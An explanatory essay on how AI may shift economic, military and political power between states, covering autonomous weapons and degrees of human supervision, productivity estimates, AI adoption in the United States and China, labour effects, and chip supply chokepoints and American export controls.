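# How AI may shift economic, military and political power, and why human supervision is still argued for

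## What power and human supervision mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things for which people need intelligence, such as writing a program or spotting a ship in a satellite photograph. Governments want it for ordinary reasons, including cheaper services and faster growth, but they also suspect it will change the balance of power, meaning how capable rival states and other actors are relative to one another. Companies and armed forces are giving AI systems work that people used to do, which raises the question of human supervision. Human supervision means that people can understand, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does, and are responsible for the result.

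Both concerns are older than today's systems. On 1 September 2017, the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told students that whoever leads in AI would become "the ruler of the world" (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). The remark sounds less like a threat in context, because he also said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how (Associated Press, 2017, *Putin*).

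The worry about supervision reached governments a few years earlier. In April 2013 the British weapons campaign group Article 36 asked the British government, in *Killer Robots*, to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Christof Heyns, a United Nations human rights investigator, used a looser phrase that year when he told the UN Human Rights Council that people should keep meaningful control over weapons of war "in one way or another", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*.

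The first question is whether AI redistributes power, and if so, to whom. The second is whether human supervision can survive when states and companies compete to act faster. The answer to the first affects the second. If AI gives a state only a slight edge, the state loses little by having people check what the AI does, but those checks seem like more of a disadvantage as the edge becomes more valuable.

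### Power, and why it is relative

The political scientist Joseph Nye, in his 2011 lecture *The Future of Power*, defined power as the ability to affect others to get what one wants. He listed three ways of doing this: coercion, payment, and attraction or persuasion. The usual division into military, economic and political power is broadly similar. Economic power is the ability to produce goods and services, and to use the resulting wealth to pay, invest, lend or withhold trade. Military power is the ability to win wars, or to deter and compel others by threatening force. Political power is the ability to govern a population and to persuade people at home and abroad.

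Persuasion is the easiest of these to underrate. The political scientist Robert Dahl had defined power as getting others to do what they otherwise would not. Nye criticised this definition because it leaves out the power to decide which issues come up and to shape what people want. A country whose chatbots answered the rest of the world's questions might have much of this influence without threatening or paying anyone.

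Economic strength tends to become military strength over time. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives figures for the Industrial Revolution (CNAS 2021). In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent, China six and India less than two, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land surface. People who expect AI to remake the balance of power often have a precedent like this in mind. The shift took more than a century, though, and factories were surely not the only cause.

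Such comparisons depend on relative position. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units of goods a year, and ten years later one produces 110 and the other 130. Both produce more than before, which is an absolute gain. But the slower-growing country's share of their joint output has fallen from 50 per cent to about 46, which is a relative loss. Its government may mind this loss more than it enjoys the extra ten units if the two countries are rivals.

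Britain went through something like this before the First World War. According to *British Relative Economic Decline in the Aftermath of German Unification* (Crafts, 2020), British output per person grew by 0.81 per cent a year between 1871 and 1913, or about 40 per cent in total, while German output per person grew by 1.48 per cent a year. Germans were still poorer than Britons in 1913, but their output per person had risen from 56 to 74 per cent of the British level. In manufacturing, Germany had overtaken Britain. Its share of world production rose from 4.9 per cent in 1880 to 14.8 per cent in 1913, while Britain's fell from 22.9 to 13.6 per cent.

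Crafts finds that Germany's industrial expansion reduced Britain's national income very little, so living standards were not much affected. But Britain's position as a power came under strain. The Economics Observatory, a British economics website, recounts a historical argument that British industry had fallen behind its rivals by 1940 but still had to support a vast empire and its armed forces, and that the country relied more and more on American factories.

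The Open University's teaching text *Relative gains* explains why realists in international relations think a government might give up real income to protect its rank. On this view, states have to rely on themselves for security, and a rival can turn its larger gain into a larger army. States also worry about lopsided dependence, because a state that others cannot do without can threaten to cut them off. Two countries may therefore turn down a bargain that would enrich both.

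That conclusion is weaker when there are more than two players. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* argues that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two rivals but has much less effect as the number of competitors grows. When only two states compete, whatever one gains on the other is the other's loss, but when several do, a state that refuses a useful deal may fall behind the ones that accept it. So it matters whether AI is a contest between just the United States and China or among more countries, and governments that describe it as a two-way contest will probably behave as though it were one.

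### The inputs to AI, and who holds them

A model is the trained program at the centre of an AI system. It is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what output follows from a given input. The developer sets these numbers by training the model, which means repeatedly running examples through it, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error.

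An agent is a model that works through a task using tools, such as a web browser or a company's files. It chooses an action, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one. For example, it can book a flight instead of just explaining how, as a chatbot would. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Publication is very hard to undo because the developer cannot recall the copies.

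Making and running AI systems takes five inputs. Compute is the capacity to train and run models, mostly specialised chips in data centres. American companies hold the largest share. Energy is mainly a steady supply of electricity for those data centres. Data are the training examples: text, images, computer code, recordings of people at work and the output of other models. Skilled people build the chips, run the training and decide what to try next. Algorithms are the design of a model and the procedure for training it.

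The inputs can partly replace one another, since a better algorithm gets the same result from fewer chips. But a government can keep some of them from a rival much more easily than others. Chips have to be shipped and power stations are hard to hide, whereas an algorithm can leave the country in a published paper or with an engineer who changes jobs.

The United States and China have the most capable AI industries. Middle powers, such as Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea, have substantial economies and armed forces but rely to some degree on others for chips or the best models. Companies matter nearly as much as states because they build the frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States. DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the leaders in China, and both have published the weights of many of their models.

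Military contractors are another group. Anduril makes drones and the software that coordinates them, and Scale AI sells AI systems for planning and command. How much say a supplier keeps over its product is in dispute. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* mentions the February 2026 quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, partly over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

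Power can shift from one state to another, which Nye called power transition, or from states to companies, movements and other non-state actors, which he called power diffusion. He attributed diffusion to the falling price of computing, which dropped a thousandfold between 1970 and 2000 and let many take part in world politics who could not have afforded to before.

AI could spread power or concentrate it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likens AI to electricity or the combustion engine, a general-purpose technology with uses in many industries. It argues that if armies can adapt commercial AI, the technology will spread quickly and leave its inventors only a short lead. If only the wealthiest countries and firms can afford the necessary computing, their advantage will grow.

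The same article warns against assuming that whoever invents a technology will gain the advantage from it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first saw it as a base for planes that would spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it as a mobile airfield, which changed naval warfare. Putin's remark leaves out this difference between inventing a technology and using it well, since a country can lead in AI research and still make poor use of the results.

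### One ship and three degrees of supervision

For decades, navies have had automatic systems that defend warships against missiles, and these systems are a good example of what supervision can mean. Radar detects an approaching object, a computer works out its path and whether it threatens the ship, and a rapid-firing gun shoots it down. If the missile flies at 300 metres a second and the radar picks it up 24 kilometres away, the crew has 80 seconds before it reaches the ship.

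With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves, so it does not fire if that person does nothing. The computer marks an object as hostile and recommends firing. An officer looks at the screen, perhaps checks whether a civilian aircraft is due in the area, and gives or refuses permission.

With a human on the loop, the system detects, selects and fires on targets by itself while the officer watches and can stop it. If the computer misidentifies a civilian aircraft as a missile, the officer has to notice the error and stop the system before the gun fires, so hesitation endangers the aircraft instead of protecting it as it did under the first arrangement.

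Without the officer, the system runs through the same steps, but nobody can interrupt it. People still switch it on and choose which part of the sky it covers and what speeds and flight paths count as a threat.

A navy has reason to move down this scale because an attack can leave little time for human approval. If the missile flies at 900 metres a second, the 80 seconds shrink to 27. If four such missiles arrive together, an officer who must approve each shot has less than seven seconds for each.

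In 2013, people already disagreed about whether setting a weapon's limits in advance counts as human control. A British minister told the House of Commons that June that a few defensive systems could run in automatic mode but that a person always set the parameters, according to the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). Article 36 had rejected that standard two months earlier. It pointed out that humans would set some parameters for any weapon anyone imagines, so setting them cannot be enough. It wanted the operator to have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting the target and the likely effects. It also wanted a person to take a positive action to start each attack, and people to be accountable for the outcome.

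The ship is the hardest case for Article 36, which partly concedes this in its own paper. Defenders of such systems argue that the operator understands what the sensor responds to, and controls where and for how long it runs. That seems a fairly good argument at sea, where little else flies straight at a warship at such speed, but it is far weaker in a city. British military doctrine from 2011, which Article 36 quotes, made a similar distinction. It said that some autonomous operation was probably already achievable where targets were easy to tell apart, but that this would be little help in cluttered towns and coastal waters.

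The degree of supervision often depends on how people choose to use a machine, not just on its hardware. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone, and the company has marketed it with an operator on the loop. Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive described an operator making the final decision to attack, which puts the human in the loop. The Pentagon's own three categories (semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous) match the loop terms only roughly.

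Approval can also become outdated before an attack takes place. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, seen from the air 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts for them one by one, it is doubtful that anyone approved these targets, even though a person approved the attack.

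### Advice, weapons and whole programmes

Much military AI does not fire weapons. A decision-support system, for example, gathers data and recommends actions, which a person approves or rejects. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. On the ship, a display that ranks approaching objects by danger is decision support. If the same software is connected to the gun and no longer needs a person's approval, it becomes part of an autonomous weapon.

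The distinction matters for law and design, but it is a poor guide to how much influence the software has. Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video automatically, began as a way to sort images. But people can attack only what they know about, so a system that finds and ranks targets strongly affects who gets hit, even when a person makes every decision. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. According to Just Security, AI was already automating or advising on the steps before and after the shot in the war in Iran. Scale AI's idea of "agentic warfare" goes further, with agents that plan and carry out several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. It is unclear where this would fall in the Pentagon's categories, because they describe weapons.

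So far, supervision has applied to a single attack. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that Article 36 asked for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and that others adopted the phrase without mentioning individual attacks. The phrase could then mean control over each attack, a weapon's critical functions, or the weapon system in general.

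Supervision can also cover a whole programme or institution. For a navy, this includes which systems it buys, who tests them, the rules under which crews switch them to automatic, and whether a legislature can find out what is happening and stop it. Civilian organisations face the same choice of level. A firm can have an engineer read every change an AI agent makes to its code while no one on the board asks why the agent has access to the payroll.

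Supervision can be strong at one level and almost absent at the other. An officer may approve every shot on a ship whose software no outsider has examined, or a parliament may study an automatic system closely and knowingly accept that nobody will approve its individual shots. In 2013 British ministers promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Yet, as Article 36 complained, the government did not publish its legal reviews of new weapons, kept its rules of engagement confidential, and would not commit to telling parliament before deploying an autonomous weapon.

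## How AI becomes economic strength

AI changes the economic balance between countries only if it makes some grow faster than others. For that to happen, AI must make tasks cheaper and firms must reorganise their work around the cheaper tasks. When enough firms do so, national output rises, and the government can tax the extra output and spend some of the revenue on arms.

### From a cheaper task to a bigger budget

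A study published in 2025 found that AI assistance raised the number of issues customer support workers resolved per hour by 15 per cent, and less experienced workers gained most, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). At that rate, each issue takes about 13 per cent less time. A company that spends a tenth of its budget on support staff would save about 1.3 per cent of its costs if it cut their hours to match.

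Larger savings usually require a firm to change how it works. The first factories to use electricity mostly put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the old shafts and belts. Productivity rose much more in the 1920s, after engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, that AI may be at a similar early stage. They estimate that the United States has more than five million chips dedicated to AI, enough to produce in a single day several times as much text as all the books ever written. Yet they think that output on this scale has not changed the foundations of national power, either because the models are not good enough or because people have not found the right way to use them.

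If AI eventually adds 2 per cent to the output of a country that produces $10 trillion a year, the gain is $200 billion a year. A government that collects 30 per cent of output in tax gets an extra $60 billion, and if it spends a tenth of this on defence, the armed forces get $6 billion. The revenue could be smaller if AI shifts income from wages to company profits, which firms can often book in another country. Extra defence money also does not immediately produce more weapons, because a shell factory needs explosives, machine tools and trained workers.

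The process can stall well before that if organisations cannot absorb AI. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, made this point about armed forces when he told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to someone whose "jaw is wired shut". It also applies to an insurance company whose managers do not know what to do with AI. Energy is another limit, because utilities often need years to build the power stations and grid lines that data centres require. Poorer countries face more basic obstacles. In early 2026, 15.4 per cent of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), against 27.5 per cent in the Global North. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) attributes the gap to unreliable electricity, poor internet access and a lack of digital skills.

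Regulation and supervision also reduce the saving. If an AI system drafts in a minute what takes an engineer an hour, but the law requires the engineer to spend half an hour checking the draft, the firm saves about half the engineer's time instead of nearly all of it. The check may well be worth the money, but a less careful competitor avoids that cost. Finally, AI cannot yet do some work at all, much of it physical, such as fitting a kitchen that a model has planned.

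### How large the gain could be

Economists have a simple formula for adding up such savings:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. *AI Economics* (2026) splits the formula, which is based on Hulten's theorem, into four factors: the share of tasks that AI can do, the fraction of those tasks where using it is worthwhile, labour's share of the cost, and how much labour AI saves on each task.

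In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu used this method to estimate the gain over ten years. He treated about 20 per cent of American work, weighted by wages, as exposed to AI, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of that within a decade, or 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks. He put the saving in labour costs on those tasks at 27 per cent, the average from two experiments, one of them an earlier version of the customer-support study. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving was about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying this by the share of tasks automated gives a gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn.

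Acemoglu's arithmetic is right, but the inputs are out of date. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census Bureau data, finds that 18 per cent of American firms used AI in at least one part of their business during the winter of 2025–26, and that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. A higher share of workers, about 41 per cent, said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Models can also do more than in 2023, when they mostly answered questions and the exposure ratings Acemoglu used were produced. Between May 2025 and March 2026, the number of code changes associated with AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rose from 83,000 a month to 2.3 million, according to Microsoft.

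The table puts newer figures into the same formula. Labour's share of costs stays at about 53 per cent throughout.

| Case | Tasks AI could affect | Portion of those where firms use it | Labour saving | Total productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Adoption as of early 2026 | 20% | 32% | 27% | 0.9% |
| Twice as many tasks within reach | 40% | 32% | 27% | 1.8% |
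| Wide use and larger savings | 50% | 80% | 50% | 10.7% |

The second row overstates the effect of AI as firms use it today. It counts every exposed task in an adopting firm as done with AI, but 57 per cent of adopters use it in three or fewer business functions. As a forecast for the mid-2030s, the row is probably too low, because adoption is rising. The 40 per cent in the third row and all the figures in the last row are assumptions. The last row comes to about one percentage point of extra growth a year, which would be a lot for a rich country.

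The average saving is the least certain number, since the careful measurements come from a few kinds of work. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's framework with their own reading of the evidence and got a median estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his. The formula is therefore mostly useful for identifying which number people disagree about, and doesn't settle whether AI's effect is small.

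### If AI automates research and labour

The formula also leaves out new ideas, the source of much long-run growth, because it counts only savings on existing tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes this its main criticism and argues that even a mild change, in which more research fields rely on heavy computing, could double productivity growth.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider whether AI could make economic growth about ten times faster, a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. An economy can use its earnings to build more factories, but it cannot manufacture workers, and each new factory adds less if there are no more people to run it. They argue that AI systems and robots that could do nearly everything people do would remove this limit, because the economy could then build its own workforce.

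Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and does $50,000 worth of work a year after running costs. If its owner spends half of that on more machines, the stock grows by 25 per cent a year and doubles in a little over three years. A human workforce grows by perhaps 1 per cent a year, and each new worker takes about two decades to raise. If the machines also do research and find a way to make each machine do $60,000 worth of work a year, the growth rate rises to 30 per cent, which pays for more research. Growth could then keep accelerating for some time.

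Explosive economic growth from AI depends on several conditions. Machines have to do nearly all tasks, including physical ones. Research effort has to grow at least as fast as new ideas become harder to find. Energy, minerals and factories have to keep up, and governments and voters have to allow it. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be very confident of it.

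Critics mainly point to bottlenecks. If a project takes 100 hours of work and AI reduces 90 of them to nothing, ten hours remain, so the project goes ten times faster at most, however fast the AI becomes. In drug development, a model may propose a molecule in an afternoon, but a trial that follows patients for two years still takes two years. The tasks AI speeds up also come to matter less to the economy. Farming became much more productive over the last two centuries, and partly for that reason it is now a small share of rich economies.

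The economists Jones and Tonetti point out that when a firm automates gradually, it switches each task from a worker to a machine once the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes later, if the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have.

Still, a tenfold speed-up spread over 20 years would mean growth of more than 11 per cent a year, so bottlenecks are a better argument against endless acceleration than against a large jump. The disagreement is mostly about whether AI can eventually do the last ten hours too, which would remove the bottleneck, or whether people must do them for technical or legal reasons. Software offers only a little evidence so far. Microsoft reports that programmers worldwide uploaded code 78 per cent more often in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the number of American software developers rose by 8.5 per cent in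 2025. That looks more like people working with machines than machines replacing people, though more code does not necessarily mean more useful software.

### What a growth gap does over 20 years

The balance of power depends more on the difference between two countries' growth rates than on either rate alone. If one economy grows faster than another by g a year, the ratio of their sizes grows by a factor of e^(gT) over T years. If two economies start out equal and one grows one percentage point a year faster, it will be about 22 per cent larger after 20 years (e^(0.01 × 20) ≈ 1.22). With a gap of five points, it will be about 2.7 times as large, and could spend about 2.7 times as much on defence while devoting the same share of its income to it.

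The formula fits Germany's catch-up with Britain before the First World War quite well. A growth gap of 0.67 percentage points a year over 42 years implies a factor of about 1.32, which matches the actual change in the ratio of their outputs per person.

If one country got the entire gain that Acemoglu estimates and its rival got none, the ratio would change by little more than 1 per cent in 20 years. A gap of five points would require something closer to the explosive scenario in only one of the countries. If both adopt AI at the same pace, even very fast growth might barely change their relative position.

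### Inventing AI or spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the pace of adoption decides such contests. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the big gains from a general-purpose technology arrive decades after its invention, as it spreads through ordinary industries, and that the country that spreads it most widely pulls ahead, even if it did not invent it. He rejects the common idea that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits while it has them to itself. In his view, a country needs a large supply of competent engineers, and the schools and technical standards that produce them, more than a few brilliant scientists.

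One of his cases is the United States between 1870 and 1914. It became more productive overall than Germany, although Germany seemed better placed to lead the new science-based industries, with the world's best chemists and firms that dominated synthetic dyes. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, which let American manufacturers turn out interchangeable parts for guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Colleges trained mechanical engineers in large numbers, and industry standardised things like screw threads, so methods could move easily from one factory to another. He makes a similar argument about Japan, which led in parts of electronics in the 1980s without overtaking the United States.

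The theory is persuasive, but it is based on only a few cases. The United States also had a huge home market and plenty of coal and land, so it is hard to say how much standardized screw threads contributed to its rise.

AI might also break the pattern. AI systems already help to build their successors, which electric motors could not do. If this speeds up enough, a country might turn a small lead in invention into a large one before others catch up. AI could also help to spread itself. Factories needed engineers to electrify them, but an agent that can read a firm's files and write its software might do the work of many of the engineers on whom Ding's argument depends. Procurement rules, old machinery and managers who distrust AI would still be obstacles. As long as they determine how fast AI spreads, Ding's view seems the better guide.

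### American and Chinese adoption

In Ding's view, the number of firms that use AI well matters more than who has the best model. The United States has the leading AI companies, but it is not an obvious leader by this standard. Microsoft estimates that 33.0 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, which put the country 21st in the world. Singapore was at 64.3 per cent, and France, Ireland and Norway were close to 50 (reported in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026).

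China's official count is much higher. More than 700 million people there, over half the population, had used generative AI by June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). This does not show that China is ahead of the United States, at 33 per cent, because the two figures were produced by different methods. Microsoft bases its estimates mainly on data sent back by Windows computers. An earlier round put the United States at 26.3 per cent and China at 15.4, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). That would be only about 150 million working-age Chinese, far below the official number even allowing for a year or so of growth. Microsoft has limited data from parts of China, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns. The official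 figure presumably includes people who have used a chatbot only once.

Figures for firms are more relevant to Ding's argument, but they are no easier to compare. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 per cent of American businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In China, more than 30 per cent of larger manufacturers used it by June 2026, according to People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026). The American figure includes small businesses, which the Chinese one leaves out. Among very large American firms in information, finance and professional services, the share is 50 to 60 per cent.

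Other numbers vary even more. China Innovation Watch, a newsletter, cites an estimate that AI use among Chinese industrial firms rose from 9.6 to 47.5 per cent in one year, and rightly says that such a jump needs scrutiny. For the United States, *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists 55.9 per cent for September 2026. This figure covers customers of Ramp, a payments company, and counts any business that paid for an AI product that month.

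So nobody can say with much confidence which country is ahead in adoption. The United States may be ahead in offices and China in factories. The Chinese government is pushing for adoption in factories. A policy document translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets targets of 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 typical uses that other manufacturers can copy. It reads almost like an attempt to apply Ding's theory, although a target for the number of agents doesn't measure whether they will save money. American export controls on chips could also limit how many agents Chinese firms can afford to run.

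### Who gets the money

A country's economy can grow while many of its people gain little. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk who earns $40,000 a year with AI software that costs $10,000. The AI supplier gets $10,000, and the other $30,000 goes to the firm's owners or, if competition forces prices down, to its customers. The clerk loses the whole wage and perhaps some political leverage. Acemoglu expected AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from labour, for roughly this reason.

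Workers can gain too, when AI makes them more productive and demand for what they produce grows. The customer-support study found the largest improvements among the least experienced workers, but such improvements help only people who already have the job. According to The Straits Times, a Stanford study from August 2026 found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had lagged in the occupations most exposed to AI, largely because firms were hiring fewer people of that age. The Stanford researchers do not claim that AI caused this, and a June assessment by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and employment in the United States as a whole.

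When software from California does the work of a clerk in Manila, income moves from the Philippines to the United States. The Philippines has reason to worry, since its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion. Worldwide, the number of call-centre workers is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak and has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. The decline began in rich countries around the time AI chatbots appeared. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, about half of the call-centre workers who change jobs move to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 per cent move to better-paid jobs in areas such as software or technical support.

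But Philippine contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. This could happen if companies are moving the remaining work to cheaper countries while the total shrinks. AI may help them move it. An early translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 per cent, and the economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that something similar may be happening now, as language becomes less of an obstacle to hiring abroad. It is uncertain how long the Philippine growth will last. The industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, and American politicians are trying to bring call centres home, which would hurt the industry regardless of AI's effects.

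The economist JC Punongbayan, writing in The Straits Times, sees an opportunity for the Philippines in more specialised services, including the supervision of automated processes. Those jobs need people with experience and good judgement. Recruits used to gain both by handling simple calls, which are the easiest for firms to automate.

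## Who controls chips, computing and models

American export controls can limit how many AI agents Chinese firms run because so few companies can make advanced chips. This makes advanced chipmaking a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can deny others access. A chokepoint depends on how hard suppliers are to replace, not just on their market share. A firm with 90 per cent of sales has little leverage if its customers could switch to a competitor within months, but a firm with half that share can have a lot if a new competitor would need ten years to catch up.

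### From a lithography machine to a trained model

Chipmakers use lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto silicon discs with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. The research group Epoch AI thinks China probably won't have advanced lithography machines of its own until after 2030. Older machines can print fairly fine patterns by exposing the silicon several times, but this is slower and more expensive.

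Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A very rich company can therefore design its own chips instead of buying Nvidia's. Smaller customers find it harder to switch, partly because programmers have written so much AI software for Nvidia's hardware.

TSMC, in Taiwan, then makes almost every leading AI chip. SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, fits only about half as many transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) into the same area. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data quickly. Almost all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A buyer can switch between these three if they have spare capacity, but a country that none of them will supply has to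 develop its own memory. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory.

The finished chips go into data centres. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country. Other countries can build them too if they have the electricity. Supplying that electricity is a problem even in the United States, where a new power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

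Akimitsu compares the stages using an index that competition authorities use. It squares each supplier's percentage share and adds up the results, so four equal suppliers score 2,500 (4 × 25²) and a monopoly scores 10,000. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. For minerals, the index uses countries' shares instead of firms' shares.

| Stage | Largest suppliers | Index |
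|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud computing | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | Largest provider, 19% | about 1,150 |

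Trained models are the easiest stage for a customer to replace. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models and lets them switch in minutes. But nearly all the companies that build frontier models are American or Chinese, so a government that wants to depend on neither country has very few alternatives.

### How a chokepoint becomes leverage

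In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that lopsided trade gives one state power over another. Suppose a small country sells 40 per cent of its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up 2 per cent of the neighbour's imports. If the trade stops, the small country has a recession and the large one finds another supplier. Both governments know this, so the large country can often get its way without stopping the trade. Akimitsu notes, in summarising Hirschman, that a large state may even seek out smaller trading partners to make them dependent.

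The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied a similar idea to global networks in 2019 and called it weaponised interdependence. Much of the world's finance, data and manufacturing runs through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can shut out its rivals (their "chokepoint effect") and collect information from whatever passes through (their "panopticon effect"). The United States does not make EUV machines, but it has some say over where the Dutch company ASML can sell them because they contain American parts. A government with access to a cloud company's records could learn which foreign laboratories were training large models.

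Using this leverage encourages the other side to find substitutes. Suppose a Chinese data-centre operator can buy a foreign chip for $20,000 or an equally good domestic one for $30,000. If it trusts the foreign supplier, it buys the foreign chip and saves $10,000. But if it sees a one-in-four chance of an embargo that would cost it $60,000 per chip in lost business, the foreign chip's expected cost rises to $35,000. The operator then buys the domestic chip, and its money helps the domestic chipmaker develop a better one.

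A chip embargo gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would have struggled to win, because Chinese developers have been reluctant to buy Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that these developers would keep training on Western chips for at least the next few years when they could get them, because the software for Chinese chips was unstable and poorly documented.

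### Who has the compute

As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing performance and China 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI, which counted the chips in large clusters. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, repeats these figures in *The AI Balance of Power*.

A newer estimate, from October 2026, is based on customs records and domestic production. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The two estimates measure different things, so the drop from 15 to 10 per cent does not show that China fell behind.

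China's share is lower when measured by ownership. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the compute in leading AI chips, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by then (the H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute). That is about 4 per cent of the world total of 17.1 million given by Stanford HAI, so including it would raise China's share to roughly 9 per cent. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, though, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

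National shares also don't show how few companies own the compute. According to Epoch AI's data, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of what is called American compute belongs to these five firms, and some of it is in other countries.

### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, and the government then tightened the limits. In November 2023 it also began requiring licences for chips going to companies based in China, or with a Chinese parent, wherever they would use them. The law firm Hogan Lovells traces this rule in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce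 Department agency that runs export controls.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended licensing to the whole world and, for the first time, to the weights of closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. About 150 countries would have faced limits on how many chips they could buy. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

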